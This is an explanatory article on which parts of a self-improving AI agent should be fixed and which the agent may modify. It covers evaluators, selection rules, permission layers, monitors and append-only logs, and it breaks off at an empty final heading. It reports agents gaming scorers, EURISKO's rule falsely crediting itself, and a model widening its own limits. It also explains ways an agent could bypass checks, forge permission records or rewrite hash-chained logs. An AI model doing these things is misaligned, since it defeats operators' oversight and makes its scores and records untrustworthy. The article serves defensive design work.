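# Fixed and modifiable parts of self-improving AI agents

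## What a self-improving agent can change about itself

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. In current systems, a large language model makes those decisions. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set in training. The rest of the agent is called the harness, and it includes the prompts that instruct the model, the tools the model can call, its memory, the control code that runs the steps in a loop, and the settings. A self-improving agent changes some of its own parts and keeps the changes for later runs.

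*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lasting changes to an agent's weights or harness from changes to its working state, such as a half-finished plan, which vanishes when the task ends. An agent that revises its plan has adapted, but its next run starts with the same weights and harness.

The idea of self-improving machines is older than language models. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines that design better machines, and in the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that EURISKO depended heavily on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules. Software now does much of that judging, so designers have to decide whether the agent may rewrite that software, or the parts that restrict and record what the agent does.

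### One cycle of improvement

Improvement proceeds in rounds. The agent runs on a set of tasks, and an evaluator (code, tests or another model) scores the result. The agent, or a second model working from records of its runs, proposes a change and applies it to produce a candidate version. A selection rule then uses the candidate's scores to decide whether to keep it, and the next round begins. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write a round as three functions. P builds a candidate from the current agent A(t), F attaches feedback to the candidate, and R compares it with the current agent and settles what the next round starts from:

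A(t+1) = R(A(t), F(P(A(t))))

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, ran this cycle on a small scale with an agent that fixes bugs in Python projects. The agent began with a 142-line harness in four files, which handled the history shown to the model, the control loop, the tools, and the checks before the agent stops. The model stayed frozen. A second model read the records of runs on twelve development tasks and rewrote one file at a time. A rewrite was kept only if it ran properly, did no worse on eight validation tasks, and used fewer than 110,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per task. Three of the four rewrites passed. The other raised the limit on the agent's turns from 12 to 18. The agent's score on the development tasks rose sharply, but its validation score fell and its token use exceeded the limit, so the rewrite was rejected.

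On 40 tasks kept out of the search, the original harness solved 2 and the evolved one solved 16. Shah and Kathrotia also tried two searches without a validation step. In one, the second model could write only a text file of rules, and the agent solved 1 task. In the other, the second model rewrote all four files at once, and the agent solved 17 tasks but used nearly ten times as many tokens as the evolved harness. Both of these searches used 24 trial runs, so the gap between 1 and 17 probably comes from what the second model could edit. The gap between 16 and 17 is too small to be meaningful.

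Many systems keep multiple versions in an archive instead of just one, and later rounds can branch from any version in the archive. Each version has a lineage, the chain of earlier versions it descends from.

### What current agents change

Zhou and colleagues sort an agent's changes to itself by target: weights, context (the instructions and other text that the model receives), memory, skills, harness code, and a category for other changes, including those to data strategies and experiment configurations. GEPA improves prompts by using records of past runs to propose revised instructions, which it tests before keeping any. ReasoningBank extracts strategies from successful and failed runs and adds them to memory for the agent to retrieve on later tasks. A skill is a packaged routine for one kind of job, and TRACE revises a skill by comparing cases where it worked with cases where it failed.

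An agent can also gain new tools. ToolMaker, one of the systems that Ren and colleagues review, turns a method from a scientific paper into a tool that an agent can call, installing the software it needs and debugging it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, edits its own control code and archives the tested versions. In SEAL, a model changes its own weights by writing training material and training on it. Its later performance is used as a reward to train it to write better material.

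Some agents can also change the procedure that produces their changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the component that does the tasks and the component that proposes edits into one editable program, so the agent can edit both. Over successive rounds, their agents developed persistent memory and performance tracking, which helped them find further improvements. This ability is still unusual. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a preprint survey, grades systems on five levels. Level 3 systems propose, apply and validate changes using a procedure they cannot alter, while level 4 systems can also rewrite that procedure. Of the roughly eighty harness methods in the survey's table, nine are at level 4 and the rest are at level 3.

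Such labels give only a rough idea of how far a change reaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates writing new skills as medium risk, editing the agent's own system prompt as high and fine-tuning its weights as very high. But Ren and colleagues treat a skill as a reusable update that can sit in a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or the weights, so preventing the agent from changing one of these does not by itself prevent it from changing its skills. In the system that *EvoAgent* (2026) describes, a skill can name existing plug-ins, which load along with it. Changing a skill can therefore change which tools are available to the agent, even though the agent cannot add or edit tools.

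### The modifiable surface

The modifiable surface is the set of parts that the agent's own changes may alter. Write the whole system in round t as a pair,

x(t) = (m(t), f),

where m holds the parts that self-changes may write and f holds those that they may not. One round takes (m(t), f) to (m(t+1), f). Each part in f is a fixed component, and together the fixed components make up the immutable core. The symbol f carries no round number because the agent's changes leave it as it was. Operators can still replace anything in it.

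Besides the evaluator and the selection rule, designers usually want f to include a permission layer, a monitor and an append-only log. The permission layer allows or refuses the agent's actions on files, networks and programs. The monitor watches those actions and flags or stops some of them. The log accepts new entries, but nobody can change or remove old ones.

Existing systems differ widely in what they can modify. *EvoAgent* limits self-improvement to memory and skills. The model weights, tool implementations and improvement procedure are fixed, so the paper does not claim recursive self-improvement. *Hyperagents* makes the improvement procedure modifiable but fixes the underlying model, the tasks, the evaluation protocol and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on. Zhang and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be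 able to modify its evaluation and selection as well, but they fixed the selection rule to isolate the effect of the agents' self-modification.

Whether a component belongs to the fixed part f or the modifiable part m can also depend on the time period considered. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* describes how the Red Queen Gödel Machine freezes its active evaluator during each epoch, then lets a challenger replace it if the challenger passes a check against held-out data. The evaluator is therefore part of f within an epoch but part of m over the whole run.

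### Writing, reading and supplying inputs

Placing a part in f specifies only whether the agent can modify it. The agent may still be able to read the part and may supply inputs to it.

An agent can benefit from reading information produced by parts of the system it cannot edit. In *Hyperagents*, the component that proposes edits receives the number of rounds remaining and the location of earlier results from an evaluator it cannot change. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which the search for better harnesses stalled near its starting point when the optimiser saw only scores or short summaries, whereas access to the full run records let it find recurring faults. Reading the evaluator's code is riskier, because an agent that knows exactly what a test checks can write code to pass the test instead of solving the problem.

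An agent's influence over a fixed component's inputs is harder to remove. A fixed component can be treated as a function g that turns an input u into an output g(u). If u depends on m, the agent can change g(u(m)) by changing m. Any such way of changing what a fixed component does without editing it is an indirect channel. An evaluator must have one, because a test must run the agent's code to measure anything. A monitor that watches the agent's actions and a log that records them must have one too. "Immutable" therefore means that the agent cannot write to a component, but both other relations remain possible.

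Consider a coding agent with a source folder that it may edit, a test script that scores each version, a settings file that lists the folders and network addresses it may use, a selection script that picks the next version, and a log. One reasonable arrangement looks like this:

| Item | Can the agent write it? | Can the agent read it? | Does the agent supply its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source folder | Yes | Yes | Yes: the code works on the agent's own notes and files |
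| Test script | No | Yes | Yes: it runs the agent's code |
| Settings file | No | Yes | No: only the operator fills it in |
| Selection script | No | No | Yes, indirectly: it ranks the scores that the agent's code earned |
| Log | No: old entries stay as they are | Yes | Yes: each entry describes something the agent did |

Only the source folder belongs to m, the part the agent can modify. The other four items are all fixed, but the agent interacts with almost every one differently. It has the least influence over the settings file, although it can read every line. It can't see the selection script, but it can affect which version the script selects by getting better scores, by whatever means. Adding a log entry counts here as supplying an input because it leaves earlier entries intact. The append-only rule would still allow a misleading entry.

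Designers can choose what the agent is able to read. They could hide the test script, but the agent would then have less to learn from. The runtime in *L3M* (2026) lets the agent write only inside its own working copies of code repositories. The agent can neither read nor write the directory where the harness stores its permissions, and it can reach the log only through tools. Shah and Kathrotia state a broader rule that the changeable part of a harness must never control its permission boundaries, its grader or its audit logs. They propose read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. This stops the agent from altering the grader and can hide the tests, but the grader must still run whatever the agent submits.

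### How firmly a part is fixed

A "no" in the writing column can rest on an instruction, on access control, or on physical or organisational separation.

One way to protect part of an agent is to instruct the model to leave it alone. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) tested such instructions on an agent with a tool for editing its own configuration, including the settings that limit where it may act and who may reach it. With no protection, a frontier model widened its limits on 25 of 72 ordinary requests. It did so to carry out the requests, not on its own initiative; when a request only described a goal, widening a limit was the shortest way to do what the user had asked. A prompt that listed the protected settings by name stopped every change on the 36 requests that used those names. It did not help on the 36 that described a goal, where the model saved 10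 changes with the prompt and 8 without it. A prompt that described the forbidden effects showed the opposite pattern. The exact rates are uncertain because the study used only six wordings of each kind of request and repeated them, but the prohibitions clearly covered little beyond their own wording.

Access control uses code to block changes to protected parts. Hossain and Mahmud added a check at the point where the tool saves a change. In 167 trials across two models, the models attempted a protected change in 65 trials and saved none. The check guarantees this result by design, but only for changes made through that tool. More generally, access control protects a part only if every way of changing it passes through the check.

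Separation keeps a part fixed by placing it on a machine, or under the control of people, that the agent cannot reach. For example, the agents in *Hyperagents* call closed models whose weights the agents' code cannot change. The company that runs such a model can still change it, so a part can be fixed for the agent while others remain able to modify it.

Most designs combine several safeguards. The agent in *Ouroboros* (2026) may rewrite its code and prompts under a written constitution, but it may not delete or demote the constitution's first five principles. Several models review each self-change, and an operator's emergency stop must always be able to halt every process. The constitution also forbids the agent from delaying that stop, but this rule is only an instruction, and whether the stop works depends on the underlying code and operating system.

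### Four positions

Researchers hold four main positions on what belongs in f. The first is to fix the evaluator, the selection rule, the permission layer, the monitor and the log, and let the agent change the rest. The second lets everything change, including the safeguards, but the system adopts a change only after a formal proof that it is beneficial or harmless, as in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003. Such proofs are out of reach for practical agents, so the third position is to accept a change when measured results favour it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The fourth position focuses on the model instead of the code around it. Its proponents argue that no fixed component can keep the agent's learned values from changing, and that developers must secure those values before the agent begins to rewrite itself.

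## The case for keeping the evaluator and the selection rule fixed

A self-improving agent keeps the changes that score well. If it can also edit the code that produces the score, it can raise its score either by getting better at its tasks or by changing how they are scored. Supporters of a fixed evaluator argue that changing the scoring is usually easier. The selection rule then keeps that change, and later versions build on it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search that tries many changes and keeps the high scorers can find such an edit by accident.

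### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

EURISKO, a rule-writing program from the early 1980s, had this problem. It stored each rule as a record with named fields. One field, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000 for how useful the rule had proved. All else being equal, EURISKO chose rules with higher Worth, so the number was both a score and part of the selection rule.

Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59, one of the first rules the program wrote, quickly reached a Worth of 999. At first nobody could see why it scored so high. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for other rules' work.

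The EURISKO rule H59 got its high score by falsifying the record of who had discovered what, so the records used to compute the score need protection as well as the scoring code. Lenat found it hard to stop rules from falsely crediting themselves, because they had full access to EURISKO's code and could change any safeguard he added. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He does not list its contents in his account of the episode.

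Another faulty selection rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. The rule was itself machine-made and was among the first that EURISKO eliminated, which Lenat attributes to luck. In a different order, the program could have deleted many useful rules before it reached the faulty one.

EURISKO could correct its own mistakes when its records were accurate. It once loosened a rule by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new conditions marked the rule as relevant much more often, but it was never actually relevant more often, so EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote rules against similar changes. H59 corrupted the kind of record that such corrections depend on.

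### How selection spreads the damage

The argument can be put as an optimisation problem. Shah and Kathrotia describe the improvement of a harness h as a search for

max over h of E[R(τ)], subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h0) = 1.

Here τ is the record of a run, and R is a grader that returns 1 if the run solved its task and 0 if it did not. C is the number of tokens the run used, and B is the limit on the average of C. G is the validation check that a candidate harness must pass, with the starting harness h0 as the reference. The search changes the harness h but keeps R and G fixed. If R were part of h, a harness could trivially solve the problem by having its grader return 1 for every run. If G were also part of h, nothing would block that harness.

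The agent can still have its own tests. One of the four editable modules in Shah and Kathrotia's harness checks the agent's work before the agent stops. The agent can rewrite those checks because they do not determine its grade.

Real improvements are often rare. When EURISKO searched for new circuit devices, Lenat found that about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. But a change that makes a grader return 1 may take a single line of code, and even an agent that seldom proposes such a change will probably do so eventually. If each round has an independent probability q of producing one, the probability of at least one in n rounds is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is about 63% for q = 0.01 and n = 100.

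A false score also affects which versions later rounds build on. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that keeps a bank of past solutions and picks one as the parent of the next attempt. The probability of picking a solution is proportional to

σ(10(s − s̄)) / (1 + c),

where s is its score, s̄ is the average of the three best scores, and c is the number of children it already has. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with larger numbers giving larger values.

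Suppose the bank holds two honest solutions that score 0.6 and one that scores a false 1.0, and none has children yet. The average is 0.73, so the false solution has a weight of 0.94 and each honest one has 0.21, which makes the false solution about 4.5 times as likely to be picked as either honest one. If it then produces two children that inherit its score, the average of the three best scores rises to 1.0. Each child now has a weight of 0.5 and each honest solution has 0.018, so either child is about 28 times as likely to be picked as either honest solution. The false solutions already have the maximum score, so a real gain in ability can no longer raise it.

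A fixed evaluator makes it easier to recover from a fault in the evaluator itself, because an operator can repair the code once and rescore every stored version. In Ganesan's system, the kernel, which the agent cannot write to, stores the raw output of each check and recalculates the score from that output on every read, so a corrected scale also applies to old results. If every version carried its own edited evaluator, the operator would first have to work out which scores were still comparable.

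### Autoresearch: one editable file

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has a coding agent improve the training of a small language model. The project is a simple example of the division between fixed and editable parts, though it is not strictly a self-improving agent because the agent works on a separate model.

The project has three main files. prepare.py prepares the data and contains the evaluation code. The agent edits only train.py, which contains the model and its training procedure in about 630 lines. program.md contains instructions written by a human. In each experiment, the agent changes train.py, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text outside the training data. The website Garry's List shows a run of 83 experiments in which 15 changes were kept. One of them halved the text processed in each training step, which left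 time for more steps.

The protected file, prepare.py, handles the evaluation and the data behind it. According to Verdent, a software vendor, program.md contains an instruction to modify only train.py and never prepare.py. In Hossain and Mahmud's tests, instructions of this kind prevented little beyond what they explicitly prohibited. An operator could strengthen the ban by making prepare.py read-only for the agent.

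The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) gives comparability between experiments as a reason for keeping prepare.py fixed. This applies even if the agent never tries to cheat. Suppose the agent tidied the data code halfway through a run and accidentally made the test text easier to predict. Results would improve even if the model had not, and nobody could compare the changes made before that point with those made after it.

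Karpathy fixed the selection rule less firmly. Under his instructions, a tiny gain is not worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, but deleting code without losing performance is always worthwhile. The human writes this rule, but the agent has to judge what counts as ugly, so fixing the rule's text does not fix how the agent applies it.

### The Infinity Machine: grading outside the agent's reach

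Ganesan's Infinity Machine relies on code for most of this protection. It works on research problems whose answers a program can check, such as building a circuit from fewer parts. It can also change its own prompts, tools, skills, memory and improvement procedure, which Ganesan calls the genome. A fixed kernel holds the scorers, the private test data, the archive of versions, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. Ganesan's principle is that anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

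An attempt at a problem goes through these steps:

1. An agent starts in a new sandbox that contains the genome, the problem and a practice copy of the verifier, the program that checks answers. The sandbox does not contain the kernel's code, the scorers or the private data.
2. The agent works for up to about an hour and leaves its solution in a folder.
3. The kernel opens a separate sandbox and scores the solution there, on the public data and on any private data.
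4. Later agents see the public score, which guides the search. No agent sees the private score, which is the result that Ganesan reports.

Tampering with the practice copy would not change the grade, because the kernel uses its own copy. The kernel also records the agent's tool calls itself, so a false report of what the agent ran would not help either. Private data guard against solutions that work only on the examples an agent has seen. In one task, agents searched for planets by looking for regular dips in stars' brightness. The private verifier checked whether the predicted dips appeared in later observations that no agent could read.

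Changes to the genome go through a stricter process. A second agent studies recent runs, proposes one edit and predicts what the edit will fix. The kernel rejects the edit if it touches anything outside the genome, involves more than twelve files, or changes even one byte of a kernel-owned file. If the edit passes, the kernel tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of them held out from the improvement process. The kernel can keep the edit only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel leaves the edit inactive until a human reviews it.

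The review rule makes sense if very large gains are more likely to come from a fault in the scoring than from a real advance. The only self-written change that the system fully graded raised the score on the first set from 0.927 to 0.944, a gain of 0.017. A gain of 0.3 would be almost eighteen times as large. However, the rule would miss a false gain of 0.2, and it applies only to changes in the genome, not to the solutions that agents submit to research problems.

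The kernel rejected that one change because it cost 2.02 times as much as the current version, so all the paper's research results came from the original genome. The experiment shows that the kernel can enforce a cost limit. It gives little evidence of how well the byte check would work against an agent trying to rewrite its grader, because Ganesan reports no such attempt.

### Hiding the evaluator and locking it

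Ganesan's kernel locks and hides its scorers, so agents can neither change nor read them. Locking keeps the measure the same from one version to the next, but an agent that can read a locked test can still write code to fit it. If the test checks five inputs, code that handles only those five earns a perfect score. Raising the measured score without solving the intended problem is called objective hacking.

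Hiding an evaluator's tests from the agent it scores makes it harder for the agent to tailor a solution to them, but does not stop the agent from editing them. If file permissions let the agent write to a folder it cannot read, it can still overwrite or delete the tests inside.

Using a hidden test can also reveal information about it. When the Infinity Machine searches for solutions, its private scores don't reach the agents or affect the choice of parents, so repeated attempts reveal nothing about the private data. But held-out tasks help decide which edits to the genome survive, and each decision gives the improvement process a little information about those tasks. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a system that runs for a long time needs new hidden tasks from time to time.

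Some tasks have no tests to hide from the agent, because the problem statement already defines a correct answer. A task to build a circuit with fewer gates, for example, has to define a correct circuit. For tasks like this, with an exact verifier, Ganesan's public and private tests are the same, and the kernel reruns the verifier in its own sandbox. The result is then only as reliable as the verifier.

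Hiding the verifier also has a drawback, because agents sometimes find mistakes in what they can read. In a task about arranging operations on a quantum computer, two agents discovered that their practice verifier crashed because it contained unfilled placeholders. Both worked around the fault and reported it. If the verifier had been hidden, strange scores might still have revealed the fault, but the agents could not have found it by reading the verifier.

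### Faulty verifiers in a locked kernel

Agents in the Infinity Machine exploited scoring rules that were too loose four times, usually within a single iteration. Ganesan does not report that they edited the grader in any of these cases.

One task asked for the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. Its scorer counted the network's adjustable parameters, on the assumption that this count would include every number used as a weight. After 2.5 minutes, an agent claimed a network with one parameter, but a stricter count gave five. In a task about error-correcting codes for quantum computers, Ganesan had allowed partial credit for near misses, but the formula gave so much credit that an unconfirmed candidate scored higher than a confirmed code.

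The other two incidents came from the search for planets. The first version of the checker did not test whether claimed dips in brightness were physically plausible, and agents submitted measurement glitches as discoveries. Ganesan added physical limits. In the next version, an agent noticed that the scoring put no cap on weakly supported signals and submitted 279 of them. Ganesan then required at least three dips for each full claim and capped the credit for weaker ones.

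In the fourteen main problem campaigns, 39 of the 104 recorded attempts beat the public score of the solution they started from. Ganesan attributes eight of those 39 gains, wholly or partly, to scoring faults that he later fixed. Objective hacking also occurred in another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Ganesan writes that two of his verifiers were exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them, and he considers the harness a greater remaining risk than the agent. In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the exploit before he found it in the scores. One did so when asked what might be wrong with its solution, and the other wrote its plan in its notebook. Reading agents' notes is therefore an easy check, but it would miss an agent that left its method out of them.

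Ganesan saw no attempts to read the hidden data or escape the sandbox, but he did not systematically audit the agents' records for them. He calls this an absence of observed incidents rather than a measured rate. He also did not run the same tasks with an editable evaluator, so we cannot tell from his results how much tampering the lock prevented. EURISKO is more direct evidence of what can happen without a lock, though it is a single case in a very different kind of program.

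Another difficulty arises when an agent writes the evaluator. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, one agent chooses a problem and writes its verifier. The kernel tests the verifier on cases with known answers. Another agent then tries to build invalid solutions that the verifier will accept, and the kernel runs each one to see whether the verifier accepts it. The kernel installs the verifier and starts the search only after these checks. At the end, an agent that has never seen the verifier writes its own checker and uses it to test the best solution.

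In the first of three autonomous runs, these checks prevented a false claim. The agent that chose the problem had cited a record of 215, but the auditing agent found that the public record was already 223. In the second run, the checks missed a serious error. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that set up the task had accidentally reversed the scoring range, so a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

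No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did not affect the outcome. If one had, the search would have counted it as a regression, and the final report would have omitted it. The checks had tested whether the verifier accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better solutions received higher scores. Ganesan plans to add that check before installation, because afterwards the kernel prevents agents from changing the scoring rule, even if it is wrong.

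## The case for keeping permissions, monitors and logs outside the agent's reach

If an agent can't change its evaluator, it can't raise its score that way, but the score still reflects only what the evaluator measures. Suppose a new version of a coding agent fixes more bugs because it searches the user's home folder for passwords and uses them to read a private code server. The fixes are real, the tests pass, and the score doesn't reflect the use of the passwords, so a sound selection rule keeps the version.

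Restrictions also tend to lower scores, because a rule that blocks access to a folder or a network address will sometimes prevent an action that would have helped with a task. If the agent can edit its own permissions, versions that loosen them may score higher, and selection will then favour them even when the evaluator works correctly. The permission layer, the monitor and the log protect the user and anyone else the agent's actions affect, so they need to be protected as well as the evaluator that guides the search.

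Rejecting a bad version of the agent does not undo what it did during its test run, such as sending an email. A permission layer or a monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, and a log lets people find out what happened.

### Three requirements from computer security

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that a single hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. The existing controls dealt only with errors because designers had assumed that violations would be accidental. Anderson thought there was little chance of securing such systems by adding controls later. He also put limited trust in testing a system by having a team attack it, because the team could miss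 flaws.

A self-improving agent is in a similar position to that user, since its normal work includes writing programs that change the system. It can widen its own limits without being hostile, as the agent in Hossain and Mahmud's tests did to carry out ordinary requests.

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. It must be impossible to bypass, impossible to modify without authority, and small and simple enough for people to verify.

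An agent that rewrites its harness can bypass the checker without modifying it. If the control code calls the checker before each action, the agent can remove that call, and the checker will never run. The check therefore has to sit where the rewritten code cannot avoid it, such as in the operating system or in a separate process that carries out the agent's actions.

The second requirement applies to data as well as code. If a checker reads its list of permitted folders from a file the agent can edit, the agent can change which folders the checker permits.

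The third requirement is a reason to keep the checker separate from the harness. People can review a few hundred lines of checking code once and rely on that code while the harness around it changes. If the checks are scattered through the harness, people need to review it again each time the agent modifies itself.

### Permissions across generations

Shah and Kathrotia recommend that no self-edit should give a harness wider access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had. If A(t) is the set of actions open to version t, the rule is

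A(t+1) ⊆ A(t).

If the rule holds at every step, all later versions stay within A(0), the access the operator originally granted. Shah and Kathrotia did not test this rule in their experiments.

A rule that no version may have more access than its parent fails if the agent can edit the record of the parent's access. For example, version 1 of an agent might have a settings file that permits access only to the project folder. While writing version 2, it adds the home folder to that file because one of its tools needs something there. When version 2 starts and requests both folders, the launcher checks the parent's access in the same file, finds both folders listed, and approves the request. Every later version can then have access to the home folder without breaking the rule, although the operator never granted it.

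If the launcher instead keeps its own record of version 1's access in a place the agent cannot write to, it finds one folder on record and two in the request, and does not start version 2. An operator who thinks the tool is worth the extra access can still grant it.

### Budgets when versions branch

When several versions of an agent run at once, comparing each version's permissions with its parent's is not enough. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a parent that may spend 100 units and produces two children. If both inherit the parent's limit, neither child exceeds it, but together they can spend 200. Similarly, if one child keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send data outside, the pair can send sensitive data outside, even though nobody approved that.

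Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger outside the agents that divides the parent's authority instead of copying it. If the parent received a budget B and has spent d, the budgets of its children must satisfy

b(1) + b(2) + … ≤ B − d.

A parent that has used 30 of its 100 units could give one child 40 and the other 30. The ledger retires the parent in the same transaction that activates the children. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both the parent and the children active.

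If an agent returns to an older version of its code, that version gets a new identity and needs a new authorisation, so it cannot regain its old authority or recover a budget that earlier versions spent. When an operator revokes an ancestor's authority, every descendant that depends on it loses that authority too. This includes descendants that are offline at the time, because the ledger checks their ancestry at their next request. The ledger also rejects approval of a new version if its proposer controls the reviewer.

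Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol has these properties under ten assumptions, one of which is that every protected action passes through the checker. They also ran their software on 32 cases of their own through two interfaces, and all 64 decisions were as expected. The software gave the same 32 decisions when connected to a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a modified editing tool. These tests show that the software follows its rules in cases its designers chose, but they do not involve a large population of agents looking for improvements. The prototype also does not verify who is making a request, which a real deployment would have to do. It also forbids two active versions from holding the same kind of permission, which would restrict anyone who wanted several similar agents to do the same job.

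### A monitor in a separate process

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that prevents the agent from acting directly. In OpenParallax, an open-source implementation for personal computers, the language model runs in a process that cannot open files or run commands. That process can communicate only with the model provider and a second process, the engine. The model proposes actions, and the engine checks them and carries out those that pass. The engine's checking system, Shield, therefore serves as both permission layer and monitor.

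A setup mistake would make the separation useless, so OpenParallax tests it at every start. The agent's process attempts several actions that the separation should block, such as reading a known file on the computer. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

A proposed action can go through several checks:

1. Compiled code protects the system's own files. It blocks all access to the main settings file and the audit log, whatever the configurable rules permit. The agent can still write to its memory files if the change passes further checks.
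2. Written rules allow or deny actions by type and target.
3. A pattern matcher and a trained classifier look for signs of an attack, and either can block the action.
4. A second language model judges actions that the earlier checks leave unclear.
5. A human decides the cases that remain, and the engine denies the action if nobody answers in time.

If one of these checks crashes, the engine blocks the action. The agent can neither read nor write Shield's rules. The second model sees only the proposed action, not the conversation that led to it, so the agent has fewer ways to mislead it. But it still reads text the agent wrote, so the agent may be able to influence its verdict.

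Fokou first tried the system with three language models, but they refused every harmful request whether Shield was on or off. To test Shield itself, Fokou then bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the engine, as if the agent were fully compromised. With default settings, Shield blocked 277 of them and none of 50 ordinary actions. The three that got through were ambiguous, and the second model had judged them harmless. With the strictest settings, Shield blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 ordinary actions. Shield stopped all 26 attacks on the checking system under both settings.

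These figures probably overstate how well Shield would do against new attacks. Fokou fixed gaps in the rules that early test runs had revealed, and added 17 attack patterns, before measuring the final results. Fokou also wrote the system and the tests. The true false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, even though Shield raised zero false alarms out of 50. A classifier fixed at deployment may also fall behind newer models.

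No agent rewrote itself in these tests. Shield checks the command that starts a script but does not analyse the script's contents, and this weakness would matter more for a self-improving coding agent. Such an agent constantly writes and runs its own scripts, so Shield would miss much of what it does. Fokou proposes tracking which files the agent wrote and analysing scripts before they run, but has not built either feature.

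OpenParallax also falls short of the third requirement for a reference monitor, because its trusted engine contains far more code than people could easily verify. Besides Shield, the engine includes browser automation, the memory system and a web server. Fokou acknowledges that the whole security model fails if an attacker compromises the engine.

### What a log can show

A log is useful for investigating an agent only if the agent cannot alter it. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found that it stores its audit log in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits showing that commercial coding agents could alter or delete their own local logs.

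Ge recommends keeping the log in an append-only store on storage that allows each record to be written only once, but the prototype used append-only files on the local machine. A 100-case test of the whole system included this log. Most of the experiments, however, concern a different layer, which checks whether an action fits the task, so they provide little evidence of how well the log would resist tampering.

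Many designs add a hash chain, which makes changes to old entries detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and even a small change to the data almost always changes the value. Each entry's hash covers both the entry e(i) and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)).

As a toy example, suppose a log records how many dollars an agent spends, and the hash function H returns the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (new amount), starting from a hash of 0.

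| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 7 × 0 + 5 = 5 | 05 |
| 2 | $40 | 7 × 5 + 40 = 75 | 75 |
| 3 | $8 | 7 × 75 + 8 = 533 | 33 |

Suppose the agent changes the second amount to $4. Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 39 instead of 75 and can see that something is wrong. If the agent replaces 75 with 39, the third hash should be 81, but the log still has 33. If the agent also replaces 33 with 81, all three entries agree again, and only someone who kept a copy of the original last hash, 33, could detect the change.

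Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash. A stronger function does not help if the agent can rewrite the whole chain. It also does not reveal that the agent has deleted the most recent entry, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Both kinds of tampering can be detected by checking the log against a copy of the latest hash kept outside the agent's reach.

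Even with that copy, some faults can't be detected. If the agent spent $40 on something but reported $4 at the time, the chain preserves the false amount. If nobody recorded the purchase, the chain has no gap. The entries should therefore come from a process that observes the agent's actions directly, as they do in Ganesan's kernel. OpenParallax's engine writes its own log, links the entries with SHA-256 and blocks the agent from accessing the file.

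Comparing the log with the outside world can reveal missing entries. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes that every observable effect of a run should match exactly one approved and executed action in the log, and every such action should match an effect. A payment with no log entry would fail this test, as would an entry for a payment that never happened. To check payments this way, an auditor would need an independent record, such as a bank statement.

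### Skills that stay fixed during a session

A designer may want an agent to improve its skills without letting it change those that people have already checked. Metere treats every skill as untrusted code until someone verifies it. A digital signature shows who endorsed a skill, but not that the skill behaves as described.

Each skill in Metere's design comes with a list of the capabilities it uses and one of four verification levels. While an agent uses an unverified skill, a human must approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a payment. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill, so the agent can take the irreversible actions on the skill's list without asking. A "tested" skill has also passed adversarial tests. The "formal" level requires a machine-checked proof, which Metere considers an aspiration for now. The levels are meant to reduce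 the number of approval requests, because people who face a constant stream of them start approving them without much thought.

Once a session starts, the agent cannot edit a loaded skill, extend its list of capabilities or raise its level without approval. The system treats any attempt as an irreversible action and logs the approval decision with hashes of the old and new content. An approved edit produces a new skill, which someone must verify before the next session. Without this rule, an agent could replace the contents of a tested skill and keep the "tested" label.

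The rule slows improvement because an agent that finds a better method early in a long session can't use it until the next session. An open-source framework from Metere's company, enclawed, implements the main parts of the design, including signed modules and a hash-chained log. Metere only sketches how to evaluate the verification process, so there is no good estimate of how often a harmful skill would pass verification.

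### Settings in current coding agents

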